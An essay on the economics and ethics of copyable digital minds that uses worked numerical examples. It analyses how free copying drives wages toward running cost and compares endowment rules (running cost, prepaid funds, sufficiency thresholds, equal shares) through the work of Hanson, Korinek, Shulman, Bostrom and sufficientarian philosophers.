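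Korinek writes that in the old Malthusian economy "the marginal human was dispensable" in purely economic terms. A digital mind here is dispensable in a similar sense, because switching it off would free 1,000 units of compute that would produce as much elsewhere.

This result assumes that the digital mind is the cheapest way to do the job. If a program without experiences could do the accounts with 200 units of compute, the wage would be 10,000, and a mind that needed 1,000 units would run at a loss. Creators would then have no commercial reason to make such minds for accounting. A mind that needed 800 units while its competitors needed 1,000 would keep 10,000 a year, at least until copies of it filled the trade.

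A mind that owned its hardware outright would also keep the 50,000. However, it could earn the same sum by renting the hardware out, so this income comes from wealth.

Other models support this result even though they disagree about wages. In Hanson's model, the wage equals the interest and depreciation on a computer, which is what a mind would pay to rent one. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models AI as a perfect substitute for labour and finds that adding more of it lowers the wage and the rental price of AI capital together. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), a version of the model with fixed resources ends with the wage equal to the interest and depreciation on the machine that could do the same work. Interest and depreciation make up most of a digital mind's running cost.

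The forecast that digital minds would earn only their running cost requires free entry, meaning that creators can copy any mind that earns a surplus. It doesn't require a fixed supply of land or energy sites.

A surplus could last for a while if copying were slow. Restrepo finds that workers with a skill that AI can't yet replicate may earn a large premium, which disappears once AI can do all of their tasks. The first digital minds able to do a scarce job could earn a similar premium until enough copies existed.

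Creators might also run short of money. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) point out that workers' savings help to pay for automation, so replacing workers too quickly could cut off the funds for replacing the rest. In their model, this danger ends at "automation breakaway", when the savings of those who own machines and artificial workers can pay for all further investment. A shortage of savings could slow the growth in the number of minds before that point, but afterwards human wages could collapse without reducing the funds available to make more.

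### When would human wages fall?

Matthew Barnett's 2025 article for Epoch AI argues that human wages could fall below what people need to survive. Barnett treats human-level AI as an enormous addition to the workforce, which lowers wages if other inputs don't grow as fast. Better technology would raise wages again, but Barnett expects innovation to reach its limits eventually. People would still gain from specialising in the work where AI's advantage over them is smallest, but this doesn't guarantee a living wage. Barnett's argument covers only wages, and he is optimistic that people could live comfortably on investments, welfare or charity.

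The claim that other inputs won't keep up is the weak step, because machines that can do every job can also build factories and roads. Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of humanoid robots to immigration. Wages return to their original level if the newcomers have the same mix of skills as existing workers, returns to scale are constant, and investors build enough equipment for the larger workforce.

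Only inputs in fixed supply would prevent this, and they currently account for a small part of the economy. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5%, and they note that humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth.

If fixed resources always receive 5% of income and machines are perfect substitutes for people, wages would fall very slowly as the machine workforce grows. A thousandfold increase in the machine workforce and its equipment would lower the wage by 29%, and a millionfold increase would halve it. Doubling general productivity would reverse even the halving. In the earlier worked example, where the fixed factor took half of all income, a hundredfold increase in the number of minds cut wages by 90%.

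The 5% might not stay constant. If the economy can't easily do without some resource, that resource's share of income rises as machines multiply and eventually approaches 100%, at which point growth stops. Trammell and Korinek think such a limit is unlikely to matter in the foreseeable future.

A moderate resource constraint can still change whether wages keep rising in the long run. Korinek and Suh simulate an economy that always leaves some tasks to humans. In their calibration, wages rise forever if there is no fixed resource, but if a fixed resource takes 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years, and after 25 years labour is no longer scarce relative to machines. The direction of this result is more reliable than the simulated wage levels, because Trammell and Korinek explain that data from today's economy fit different assumptions that imply very different wages after full automation.

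Owning a fixed resource wouldn't necessarily make people rich either. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) finds that automation raises the rent on something scarce if and only if it reduces real spending on the automated goods. If computing becomes cheaper and people spend less on it overall, they have more money to bid for land. If they buy so much more computing that their total spending on it rises, land rents fall.

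#### Imperfect substitutes

Human wages have better prospects if machines can do every job but people still do some of them a little differently. In an invented economy, output is (√*K* + √*L*)², where *K* is the number of machines and *L* is the number of people. With 100 of each, output is 400 and the wage is 2. With 10,000 machines, output is 12,100 and the wage is 11. Labour's share of income falls from 50% to 9%, but each worker earns 5.5 times as much.

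If there is also a fixed resource, Trammell and Korinek find that better machines raise human wages only when substitution between machines and people is weak enough. With a 5% resource share, wages rise if the elasticity of substitution is below 20. An elasticity of 20 means that a 1% change in relative costs leads firms to change their mix of machines and people by 20%.

In Hanson's model, if services that customers want from a human kept an exponent of 0.05, human wages would rise with total output even after machines had taken over everything else. A similar advantage would give digital minds much less protection, because a digital musician's closest competitor is its own copy, whereas a human musician may offer something that no machine can.

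#### When investors take equipment away from workers

Wages can also fall when no resource is in fixed supply. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which one sector uses only robots and the other uses people working with equipment. When robots improve, investors move capital out of the human sector until both sectors offer the same return. If the exponent on equipment in the human sector's production function is one third, a fourfold improvement in robots leaves each worker with an eighth of the equipment and half the wage. Wages fall unless the technology that helps human workers improves fast enough to compensate.

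The same effect appears in another of their models when machine workers get cheaper much faster than technology in general improves. If the exponent on equipment is 0.5, general technology improves by 1% a year and the price of machine workers halves every two years, the human wage falls by about 15% a year. In Hanson's model, which adds diminishing returns, it falls by 29% a year. So constant returns to scale slow the fall in human wages but don't by themselves prevent it.

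The table shows what these models imply for human wages, measured in goods. A digital mind that rents its hardware and competes with its own copies would have no lasting surplus in any row.

| Other inputs | Machines and people | Cost of a machine worker, in goods | Human wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reproducible | Perfect substitutes | Stays the same | Rises with general technology |
| All reproducible | Perfect substitutes | Falls quickly | Falls |
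| All reproducible | Imperfect substitutes | Falls quickly | Rises, unless investors move too much equipment away from people |
| Some fixed | Perfect substitutes | Stays the same | Settles at a constant level |
| Some fixed | Perfect substitutes | Falls quickly | Falls |
| Some fixed | Imperfect substitutes | Falls quickly | Rises only if substitution is weak enough for the size of the fixed share |

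## Would requiring only bare running cost change the outcome?

A profit-seeking creator already meets the bare-running-cost rule. In the worked example, free entry stopped at 100,000 minds and a wage of 10 because one more mind would have earned less than it cost to run. A law against making minds that can't cover their running cost would forbid only that extra mind, which investors already had no reason to create. In the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, part of a reading group on Bostrom's book, someone suggested that people could copy themselves as much as they liked if they were responsible for sustaining each copy. Another participant replied that this is the usual default in a simple market economy.

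A longer proposal in the same thread would treat each family of copies as a single legal person. The family would have a fixed number of votes and a fixed basic income however many members it had, so each extra copy would reduce the other members' shares. A critic pointed out that the families that copied most could still make up most of the population. Suppose running cost is 10 a year for each mind, and ten families each receive 1,000 a year. Nine families keep to 10 members, who get 100 each, and the tenth grows to 100 members, who get 10 each. More than half of the 190 minds then live at running cost.

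### Three versions of the rule

The rule could be stricter than this, depending on what counts as covering a mind's running cost. With a running cost of 10 a year and a return of 5%, three versions are:

- Expected wages count as cover. The creator shows that the mind has work paying at least 10 a year and hands over nothing.
- The creator prepays a fixed term. Ten years of running cost takes a deposit of about 77.
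- The creator prepays running cost for ever. This takes 200, which yields 10 a year.

Requiring creators to prepay a mind's running costs for ever may not raise the wage at all, even though it sounds far more demanding than requiring a job offer. Suppose the creator may take everything the mind earns, either because the law treats the mind as property, as Caplan expects, or because the mind has signed its wages away. A creator who puts 200 into the mind's fund gives up the 10 a year that the money would earn elsewhere, since the interest now covers hardware and energy, but receives the mind's wage. Making the mind is therefore profitable whenever the wage is above 10, and creators stop at 100,000 minds, just as they would without the rule. The result is the same if creators must prepay only ten years, because ten years of wages at 10 are worth the 77 they deposit.

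The result changes if the law limits what creators can take. If they may keep only half of each mind's wage, they need a wage of 20 to get their 10, so they stop at 25,000 minds. If they may keep nothing, investors have no reason to make minds. In both cases, limiting the creator's share keeps wages up, and the prepayment matters because it makes the creator pay a cost that would otherwise come out of the mind's wages.

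Prepayment could also slow copying by tying up money. A creator who borrows 200 at 8% to set up a fund that earns 5% pays 16 a year in interest, and will stop making copies when the wage falls to 16. But a creator who already has 200, and can't earn more than 5% on it elsewhere, would continue until the wage fell to 10.

### Minds that start life in debt

A copy that expects good wages might accept what Hanson calls a negative endowment, a loan for its own brain and body. Running cost already includes the repayments on the hardware, but when wages exceed running cost, a creator can add further debt to collect the surplus without owning the mind. A copy can owe at most (*w* − *c*)/*r*, the wage minus running cost, divided by the interest rate, and still cover its running cost and interest. With a running cost of 10 and an interest rate of 5%, that limit is 1,800 at a wage of 100, 200 at a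 wage of 20, and zero at a wage of 10.

The expected-wage version of the rule allows all of this, but copying lowers wages. A mind that starts with a debt of 1,800 must pay 90 a year in interest and 10 in running costs, so it falls short if its wage drops below 100. The earliest copies, who looked the safest when they were made, would be among the first to go bankrupt.

A careful lender would foresee some of this. Hanson says in a footnote that the arrangement might share risk, more like a joint investment than a simple loan. If the investor took half of what the copy earned above 10, payments would be 45 a year at a wage of 100 and 5 at a wage of 20, and they would never cut into the money for hardware.

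A ban on starting minds in debt would prevent these bankruptcies and let early copies keep their surplus while it lasted. It would probably have little effect on the final wage, because a copy can rent a machine and pay for it from each month's earnings. Shulman (2008), in *“Evicting” Brain Emulations*, describes free emulations that borrow or rent, spend their wages on the machine and face eviction if they fall behind. An owner with an idle machine would still want a tenant, and an original who liked having copies would need only the first month's rent.

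To keep investors out altogether, the law would have to forbid every claim on a new mind's future earnings, including rents set above cost. That would leave only creators who wanted the mind for other reasons. If there were enough of them, their copies could still bring the wage down to 10.

Such a ban would also prevent the arrangement through which Hanson thinks almost everyone could gain from copying. He imagines a large part of the copies' wages going to repay loans, with ordinary people owning shares in the firms that lend. To discourage default, he suggests lenders could refuse any copy whose relatives had deliberately defaulted, or lend to a family of copies as a whole. Either method would make a new mind's prospects depend on the behavior of copies it had never met.

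### Creators who don't want a profit

The rule does more to restrain people who would make minds at a loss, and there could be many such people. Caviola and Saad list several reasons besides profit why the number of digital minds might grow quickly, including an ethical wish to create happy beings and a drive among the minds themselves to replicate.

Suppose such creators want to add 50,000 minds to the 100,000 in the example. The wage would fall to about 8.2, leaving each newcomer 1.8 a year short. The rule requires the creators to cover this shortfall with a fund of about 37 for each mind, or 1.8 million in total. Creators who can't pay have to stop, but if others pay and go ahead, the 100,000 older minds also earn 8.2 and may have no fund to cover their own shortfall.

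Voting is a harder case because a voter needs to exist only on polling day. Shulman and Bostrom worry about elections being decided by who is willing and able to pay for the most "voting-clones". Running 50,000 clones for one day would cost about 1,400 in this example, so requiring creators to fund only a mind's planned lifetime would hardly deter a rich candidate. Requiring them to prepay the clones' running costs forever would raise the cost to 10 million. Shulman and Bostrom also mention making creators share their own voting power with their copies, which seems a better solution because it removes the motive for creating copies to gain votes.

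The rule would prevent some malicious uses but not others. It would stop someone from flooding a rival's trade with minds that nobody meant to support. But a person who wants a captive to torment will be willing to pay for its hardware, and a permanent fund could prolong the torment. Preventing cruelty requires rules about how creators treat minds after making them.

### Protection from being switched off

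A prepaid fund is most useful to a mind that has become obsolete. If cheaper hardware halves the running cost of new minds to 5, free entry will eventually bring the wage down to 5. An older mind that can't move to the new hardware still costs 10 a year. If its creator only had to show that it had a job, the mind is now 5 a year short and will lose its hardware once its savings run out. Ten years of prepayment delays this until the term ends. With 200 in a permanent fund, the old mind keeps running even though no employer will pay enough to support it.

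Shulman and Bostrom think economic pressure could lead to very frequent erasure of obsolete minds, since a newer mind can immediately take over the same machine. The erased minds might be psychologically mature and capable of living for a long time, yet have existed only briefly. They argue that if dying young is a serious deprivation for a being that could have lived long, such minds would have an especially strong claim to resources that would extend their lives.

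Obsolete skills can have the same effect as obsolete hardware. Shulman imagines millions of programmers copied from one person, Alice, who all specialise in one programming language. When a new language replaces it, retraining every Alice would be very wasteful, because an investor can train one worker, Bob, and copy him. The Bobs take the jobs and outbid the Alices for hardware. Shulman doubts that millions of Alices would accept this without resistance. With permanent funds, they would lose their work but keep running, which would also give them less reason to revolt.

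Hanson replied in *When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap* that hardware owners might have to promise workers a minimum quality of retirement to get them to accept a loan. He suggested "immortality in some cheap slow-speed virtual reality", though he expected societies that could avoid such guarantees to have a substantial competitive advantage. The mind in the example costs roughly 1 a year to run at a tenth of normal speed, so a fund of 20 would support it. At a thousandth of normal speed a fund of 0.2 would be enough, so a law that didn't specify a speed would require almost no endowment.

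The deposit needed also depends on the rate of return. If the economy grew fast enough for investments to return 50% a year, a creator could cover a running cost of 10 a year with a deposit of 20. If growth later slowed and returns fell to 5%, the same deposit would yield only 1 a year. A safer rule would require a larger deposit when returns were unusually high, or require the creator to give the mind its own hardware and a long contract for energy. It would also have to prevent the money from going back to the creator when the mind stopped running, or the creator would gain by switching it off.

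Permanent funding would greatly change the use of temporary copies. *The Age of Em* predicts that most emulations would be copies deleted after finishing a short task. Without an endowment rule, the creator of a copy needed for one afternoon would pay for only a few hours of hardware. If the law required an endowment of 200 per copy, the creator would have to find more work for the copy or write off most of the money, and would probably make far fewer copies.

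### The wages of minds already alive

All three versions check the new mind's finances and ignore its effect on everyone else. If 1,000 minds earn 100 a year each, adding one more lowers the wage by about 0.05, so the existing workers together lose about 50 a year. The owners of the energy sites collect 50 a year more in rent, and the newcomer earns 100.

In this example, existing workers always lose half as much as the newcomer earns, because half of all income goes to the fixed factor. If the fixed factor's share were 5%, which is closer to the share of natural resources today, their loss would equal 5% of the newcomer's wage. In both cases, the losses accumulate as more minds arrive.

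The usual reply is that this is ordinary competition. John Stuart Mill observed in *On Liberty* (1859) that whoever succeeds in an overcrowded profession benefits from other people's loss. He held that disappointed competitors have no right to protection, because people in general do better when such losses don't deter anyone from pursuing their aims. An economist would add that, unlike pollution, a fall in price doesn't destroy anything. When more contract lawyers drive down legal fees, clients save what the existing lawyers lose.

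The arithmetic of this reply is correct. If the existing minds owned the energy sites in equal shares and the newcomer got none, each existing mind's gain in rent would cancel its loss in wages. But the bare-running-cost rule lets minds start with no property, so most of them would have no rent to offset the loss. For example, a mind created when the population was 25,000 starts with a wage of 20. By the time there are 100,000 minds, its wage has halved and total rent has doubled, but it receives none of that rent. Cheaper goods don't make up for the loss, because the example measures wages in goods. A lawyer benefits when creators copy accountants, but if they copy workers in every trade, someone who lives on wages alone can buy less.

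Hanson accepts that some people would lose, but says taxing copies and compensating the losers would be better than banning copying. He also admits that governments have often failed at this, partly because the losers are hard to identify. Once wages reach 10, a tax on wages would also leave copies unable to pay for their hardware, so the money would have to come from the owners of sites and other property.

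Mill didn't extend his tolerance of competition to births. Later in the same chapter of *On Liberty*, he writes that in an overpopulated country, having more than a very small number of children is a serious offence against everyone who works for a living, because the children's competition lowers wages. The two positions are compatible because a successful job candidate takes one place from existing competitors, while a parent or creator adds new competitors.

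The new mind's own interest complicates the objection. Shulman suggested that largely selfish humans would probably agree among themselves to avoid Hanson's scenario if they could. Hanson answered that possible people, if they could take part in the deal, would prefer a chance at a short life to no life. He added that, if nobody's choices imposed costs on third parties, a free labour market should be Pareto optimal, meaning that no change could benefit one party without harming another. Shulman replied that possible future people can't take part in current deals.

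An economy can be Pareto optimal while a few owners have nearly everything and everyone else has only enough to cover their running cost. Even if Hanson is right about Pareto optimality, it shows only that stopping the copying would hurt someone, possibly including minds that would then never exist. It gives no reason to prefer the owners' gains to the workers' losses.

The comparison with ordinary competition is least convincing when losing means deletion. A disappointed candidate in Mill's overcrowded profession can look for other work, but a mind like Alice may lose her life if her wage falls below her running cost. Permanent prepayment of running costs removes that danger, and the objection is then mainly about property. Minds that start with nothing bear the fall in wages, while others receive the higher rents.

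## Would a fixed sufficient endowment stop the fall?

A sufficiency rule would give every new mind some property, so it would still have some income if wages fell. Suppose lawmakers decide that a good life takes 30 a year, 10 for running costs and 20 for everything else. At a 5% return, a creator would have to give each new mind 600. In the worked example, where the wage is 100 × √(1000/*N*), this rule would keep the population far below the 100,000 that free entry produces. But creators would still add minds whenever wages rose, and the wage at which they stopped would depend heavily on how much of the endowment they could recover.

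### What counts as enough?

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987 that it matters whether everyone has enough, and that economic inequality doesn't matter in itself. *Is Harry Frankfurt's 'Doctrine of Sufficiency' Sufficient?* (2016) explains that by "enough" he meant enough for a person to be reasonably content, which can vary with the person's aims and circumstances.

In *Sufficiency, Nature, and the Future*, Casal (2024) separates two sufficientarian claims. The Positive Thesis is that each individual should have enough to avoid deprivation. The Negative Thesis is that no further requirement, such as equality, applies. Some sufficientarians prefer a milder alternative to the Negative Thesis, which Timmer (2021) calls the shift thesis. On this view, the reasons for benefiting people further change once they have enough. An endowment rule needs only the Positive Thesis, which Casal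 observes few writers reject entirely.

Contentment would be a poor standard for setting the endowments of designed minds. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a digital mind could have preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as wanting a particular red button pressed at least once. Suppose a creator can make capable workers who are content with 12.5 a year. If an endowment only had to keep each mind content, the creator would owe these workers just 250 each and would give up 12.5 a year in interest. A creator who could collect their wages would keep making them until the wage fell to 12.5, when there would be 64,000 minds. Applying a single standard to all minds, regardless of what they would settle for, removes this incentive to design undemanding ones.

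Bostrom and Shulman think people should avoid making minds that will probably suffer, even if those minds would be glad to exist, because a creator could have engineered that gladness.

Needs are harder to manipulate than contentment. Casal cites the philosopher David Wiggins, who understands needs as what a person must have to avoid harm. *Sufficiency as Freedom from Duress* sets the threshold at freedom from "significant pressure against succeeding in central aspects of human life". For a digital mind, such pressure might come from the threat of deletion, or from having no money to retrain when its trade disappears. The extra 20 a year could pay for backups, retraining and some time off work.

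A standard could also set a length of life. Casal notes that the philosopher Roger Crisp uses eighty years of high-quality life as a benchmark. An eighty-year limit would save creators very little, because paying 30 a year for eighty years takes an endowment of 588, and paying it forever takes 600. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to count calendar years or years as the mind experiences them.

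Any particular endowment level will look somewhat arbitrary. Segall argues in *What is the Point of Sufficiency?* that no fundamental value explains why lifting someone over a threshold should make an outcome better. This is a serious problem for a theory of what makes outcomes good, but a smaller one for a law. Casal remarks that all threshold concepts, from adulthood to insanity, involve some arbitrariness, and legal systems use them anyway.

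A more practical difficulty is that a mind whose creator designed it to be miserable may stay miserable even with an endowment of 600. An endowment rule would therefore need separate rules alongside it on what kinds of minds people may create.

### How much can the creator take back?

A creator who endows a new mind with 600 gives up 30 a year in interest. If the law lets the creator take the mind's whole wage, making another mind is profitable as long as the wage is above 30. The wage, 100 × √(1000/*N*), falls to 30 when the population *N* reaches about 11,100. Each new mind works without pay and lives on the 30 a year from its endowment.

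If the creator may take only half the wage, the wage has to be 60 for the creator to get 30, so creation stops at about 2,800 minds. Each new mind then has 30 from its endowment and 30 from its work, or 60 in all. For any share *s* that the creator may take, the final wage is:

*w* = *rE*/*s* = 30/*s*

The new mind's income is also 30/*s*, because the creator's share of the wage equals the interest the creator gave up. With a share of 30%, the wage would have to be 100 for the creator to break even. That is the wage when there are only 1,000 minds, so nobody would make another one for profit.

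The law could limit how long the creator takes a share of the wage instead of limiting the size of that share. If the creator may take the whole wage for ten years and nothing afterwards, those ten payments must be worth 600 at the start, which requires a wage of about 78.

| What the creator may take | Wage when creation stops | Population | New mind's yearly income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole wage, for ever | 30 | 11,100 | 30 |
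| Half the wage, for ever | 60 | 2,800 | 60 |
| Whole wage, for ten years | 78 | 1,660 | 30 at first, 108 after ten years |

A cap on the creator's profit works less well. Suppose the creator may recover the 600 with 5% interest and must then take nothing more from the mind. At a wage of 100, a mind that handed over its whole wage would be free in just over seven years. But investors who are satisfied with 5% would keep making minds until the wage fell to 30. The interest would then equal the whole wage and the debt would never shrink, so the cap helps only the early minds.

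A secure income also lets a mind refuse to work. If every mind insisted on keeping 20 a year before it would take a job, a creator would need a wage of 50, and creation would stop at 4,000 minds with 50 each. But Hanson's argument about willing copies applies here too. Creators would look for capable minds that enjoyed the work and asked for nothing, and copies of those minds would bring the wage back to 30. The endowment protects a mind that wants to quit, and a limit on recoupment also protects it from competitors who are willing to keep working.

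#### When the creator may take nothing

Without recoupment, the only creators left are would-be parents, altruists and others who want a new mind for its own sake. Each birth uses up 600 of their wealth, so the population can't exceed total wealth divided by 600.

In the worked example, the energy sites are the only wealth. When there are 1,000 minds, the sites yield 100,000 a year and are worth 2 million, enough to give 3,333 minds 600 each. But the sites become more valuable as the population grows, so the cap rises too, until it reaches about 11,100 minds, when the sites are worth 6.67 million.

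This is the same population as under full recoupment, but only because workers and site owners each get half of all income in this economy. If site owners got a smaller share, the wealth would run out before the wage reached 30. The newcomers are better off than under full recoupment, because they keep their wages and have 60 a year even at the cap.

To reach the cap, the original minds would have to give away everything they owned above 600 each. If they gave away a tenth of their initial 2 million, they could endow 333 newcomers. The wage would fall only to 87, and each newcomer would have 117 a year.

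### A higher floor, with growth towards it

Suppose better technology doubles the demand for labour, so the 100 in the wage formula becomes 200. With 11,100 minds, the wage rises to 60. Creators who may take the whole wage now earn 60 for giving up 30, so they make more minds until there are about 44,400 and the wage is back at 30. If creators may take only half, the population grows from 2,800 to 11,100 and the wage returns to 60. If they may take nothing, the sites gain value and the wealth cap also quadruples.

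This is a Malthusian equilibrium in which income settles at a higher level. Like the farmers with the better plough, new minds gain from progress only until the population catches up. Casal quotes John Stuart Mill's 1848 complaint that mechanical inventions had "enabled a greater population to live the same life of drudgery and imprisonment". Under a sufficiency rule, progress would instead allow more minds to live at the same adequate standard, which is a large improvement. But Mill wanted later progress to go to leisure and better institutions once the population was large enough, and the rule doesn't produce that by itself.

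If programs without experiences learned to do every job for 5, existing minds would at least keep their 30 a year, as long as they held on to their endowments.

### Why the endowment might need a trust

A mind that spent 60 a year from its endowment of 600 would run out of money after about fourteen years. If its creator was taking its whole wage, it could then not pay for its hardware.

Returning the money to the creator would do more damage because it would change how many minds exist. A creator could design minds so grateful that they handed the 600 back. The rule would then cost the creator almost nothing, and the wage would fall to 10. Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent is an unreliable safeguard when someone has engineered the consent, or when an unusually compliant individual can copy itself into "an enormous exploited underclass".

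A mind could also give its 600 to a copy of itself, which could give the same 600 to the next copy. Each copy would meet the standard on the day it was created, so total wealth would no longer limit the number of births.

An inalienable trust would prevent all of this. It would pay the mind an income but would not let the mind, its creditors or its creator touch the capital. Human families use spendthrift trusts in a similar way, to protect heirs from their own debts. The mind's share of its wages would need the same legal protection. Otherwise compliant minds would sign that share away, and a one-half limit on recoupment would become full recoupment.

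The drawback is that a trust treats a capable adult like a child. A healthy mind with sound judgement couldn't use its capital to start a business or to run faster for a while. Running faster may be an unusually good purchase for a digital mind. Shulman and Bostrom note that faster hardware lets such a mind get more years of experienced life for its money than humans usually can. A reasonable compromise would lock up the first 600 and let the mind use the rest as it liked.

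No trust can protect an endowment from every thief or government. Bostrom and Shulman observe that if wars, revolutions and expropriations came at their usual intervals but on digital timescales, a person would have to live through an implausible number of them in a normal lifespan. Suppose each endowment has a 2% chance of disappearing in any year. Insuring against that loss takes 2 of the 5 percentage points the endowment earns, so a mind needs 1,000 to be sure of 30 a year. The creator then gives up 50 a year, and even with full recoupment, creation stops once the wage falls to 50, at 4,000 minds.

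Insurance works when losses are spread out, but Bostrom and Shulman think much of the expected damage from cyberattacks might come from rare events that hit many victims at once. An insurer could cover a steady loss of 2% of endowments, but not the sudden loss of half of them.

The rules must also cover what happens to a mind's capital when the mind ends. If a creator could pass it on to the next mind, they could replace an old mind without funding a new endowment. It would be safer to pay the capital into the fund that replaces stolen endowments.

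### Tying the standard to prices, wages or wealth

A law that set the endowment as a fixed sum would fail if returns fell. At 2.5%, an endowment of 600 yields only 15 a year. The creator also gives up only 15 a year, so with full recoupment, creation would resume and continue until the wage fell to 15 and there were about 44,400 minds. To keep the standard at 30, the law would have to set the income instead and let the required endowment rise to 1,200. Existing minds' endowments would still yield too little, unless their trusts had already bought assets with a guaranteed income.

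Lawmakers would also have to decide what the endowment of 30 is measured in. If it is a fixed quantity of goods, minds benefit when hardware gets cheaper. When the running cost halves from 10 to 5, a mind with 30 has 25 left instead of 20. The creator's cost is still 30, so the wage does not change.

If the law instead defines enough as three times running cost, the standard falls as hardware gets cheaper. Halving running cost lowers the standard to 15, and creators who can take the whole wage expand the population to 44,400. Another halving lowers it to 7.5, with about 178,000 minds. This might not matter to minds who wanted only computing and virtual goods, which Shulman and Bostrom expect to be cheap. But minds who needed something hardware can't supply, such as land or a human lawyer's time, would be much poorer.

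A better formula might be running cost plus 20 in other goods. Halving the running cost would then lower the standard only to 25, and the population would be 16,000 minds. However cheap hardware became, the standard could not fall below 20, and the population could not exceed 25,000 at the current demand for labour.

Tying the standard to wages would be a mistake, although it resembles familiar practices such as the European Union's poverty line, which is 60% of a country's median income. Suppose the endowment has to yield 60% of the going wage. At a wage of 100, a creator gives up 60 and collects 100. At a wage of 20, the creator gives up 12 and collects 20. The creator always profits, because the required endowment falls in proportion to the wage. Wages therefore keep falling until they reach the running cost of 10, the same level as under free entry.

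If the standard for a sufficient endowment is tied to the average wealth of existing minds, it becomes an equal-share rule, or a fraction of one, and no longer guarantees a fixed amount.

### Is enough all that justice requires?

Suppose the original 1,000 minds create all the others and take all the wages those newcomers earn. When the originals stop creating minds, each newcomer has an income of 30 a year and each original has about 363. The original's income consists of 30 from its own wage, 30 from its remaining property and 303 from the wages of about ten newcomers. The newcomers do 91% of the work and receive 45% of the income.

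Someone who accepts the Negative Thesis would see no injustice in this gap, provided that 30 is enough. In support, Casal cites research in which people above some threshold don't report greater satisfaction when they have more resources, and notes that satisfaction in North America apparently peaked in the 1950s. This is useful evidence about humans, but it may not apply to digital minds. A mind that can buy speed can turn extra money into extra life, so it is much harder to say when it stops benefiting.

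A standard of sufficiency also leaves open how many minds there should be. Populations of 2,800 and 44,400 both meet the standard of 30. Casal argues that a requirement to leave enough for others is unclear until someone specifies how many others there are, and that people who take sufficiency seriously can't be indifferent to "the needless multiplication of claimants". Each birth adds a risk that someone will fall short. If 2% of endowments disappeared each year without insurance, about 220 minds a year would lose theirs in a population of 11,100, and about 890 in a population of 44,400. So even a strict sufficientarian has reason to want a limit on recoupment or a quota on births.

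Egalitarians object to the gap itself. *Why not More Equality?* describes them as puzzled by a view that tolerates inequalities even when nothing special, such as effort or genuine choice, justifies them. The philosophers Roger Crisp and Larry Temkin debated this in 2003. Crisp imagined giving fine wine either to 10 rich people, raising their welfare from 80 to 82, or to 10,000 super-rich people, raising theirs from 90 to 92. He thought the rich had no claim to priority over the super-rich, because compassion no longer applies once a life is good enough.

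In *Egalitarianism Defended*, Temkin (2003) answered with an example about his daughters, Andrea and Becky. Both have excellent lives, but Andrea's is slightly better in every way, and she also finds a $20 bill on each weekly walk while Becky never finds one. If Temkin saw a bill on the path, he would cover it with his foot until Andrea had passed, so that Becky could find it. He thinks it is unfair that Becky is worse off through no fault or choice of her own, though he feels no compassion for her, since she lacks nothing important.

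Crisp (2003), in *Egalitarianism and compassion*, replied that Temkin's arguments missed their target. Still, the example makes it hard to believe that fairness stops mattering altogether once everyone has enough, and the newcomers' case is stronger than Becky's. They have a twelfth of what the originals have, mainly because their creators made them later, and they didn't choose the date or the terms.

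This doesn't settle how much the unfairness should count. Temkin says that any reasonable egalitarian cares about things besides equality, and one of those could be the newcomers' good lives. If the law let creators take only half of each wage, there would be about 8,300 fewer minds, and those that did exist would have twice the income. An egalitarian who valued additional good lives might hesitate to support such a law.

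## Would an equal-share endowment stop the fall?

An equal-share rule would answer the egalitarian complaint that newcomers start with less than everyone else. Whether it would also keep incomes up depends largely on who supplies the shares. *Children as Public Goods* describes this choice for human families, where creating a child creates costly entitlements that either the parents or society at large must meet.

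### Shares from a common fund

Suppose a state divides 10,000 a year equally among all minds. If there are 100 minds, each gets 100. If copying raises their number to 1,000, each gets 10, which is just enough to cover the running cost in the earlier examples.

The fund itself encourages copying. The 101st mind receives 99 a year, while its creator's own payment falls by about 1. If the creator can collect the new mind's payment, it gains about 98 a year, which comes from the other 99 minds.

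A fund can even push wages below running cost. In the worked example, total rent on the energy sites always equals total wages. If the state taxes away all of that rent and shares it equally, each mind receives as much from the fund as it earns in wages, so it can meet its running cost of 10 with a wage of 5. Creation stops at 400,000 minds, four times as many as under free entry without the fund, and each lives on 10 a year.

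Shulman and Bostrom raise this problem for a universal basic income, a common proposal for offsetting any unemployment AI causes. If digital minds can copy themselves quickly and have at least as strong a claim to the income as humans, the state could soon exhaust its budget. An equal payment would fall below what a human needs to live, towards what a digital mind needs. Humans would do no better if the state gave money to whoever would benefit most from it, because the money that keeps a human alive for a day might run a digital mind for a year.

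A human population growing by 1% a year takes about 230 years to increase tenfold, while digital minds that doubled in number every month would take less than four months. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that a universal safety net would require regulating reproduction "in the short run rather than the very long run".

Shulman and Bostrom think the alternative to regulation is to favour humans over digital minds that have equal moral status and greater need. A state could do this by reserving a fixed share of all resources for humans. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that even 0.01% might give humans most of what they want, given how much wealth digital minds could create. This would keep new digital minds from diluting the human share, but digital minds would still have to divide their own share among more and more copies.

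Dividing the fund by generation has a similar effect. The philosopher Axel Gosseries has tentatively endorsed the view that each generation, whatever its size, is entitled to an equal part of natural resources. If the original 100 minds got half of the 10,000 and 900 copies got the other half, the originals would have 50 each and the copies less than 6. Steiner and Vallentyne (2009) object in *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice* that justice is a relation between individuals. On their view, if a generation of 10 comes before a generation of 20, the first may use up only a third of the resources. That is fairer to the copies, but each original's share again shrinks with every birth.

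### Shares paid by the creator

Suppose the creator has to fund the endowment. Ten minds hold 10 units each, and one of them, A, creates another, B, and gives it 10. A has nothing left, and the other nine still hold 10 each. Total wealth is still 100, but eleven minds now share it, so the average has fallen to 9.09.

If *W* is total wealth, *N* is the population and *g* is what one more creation adds to total wealth, the average doesn't fall as long as:

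(*W* + *g*)/(*N* + 1) ≥ *W*/*N*, which means *g* ≥ *W*/*N*

Average wealth falls unless each new mind adds at least an average share to the total. Transferring property from one owner to another adds nothing. A newcomer may add something by working, since a larger workforce makes the energy sites in the worked example more valuable. But when 1,000 minds own 2,000 each, one more mind raises the total value of the sites by only about 1,000, half the 2,000 needed to keep the average from falling.

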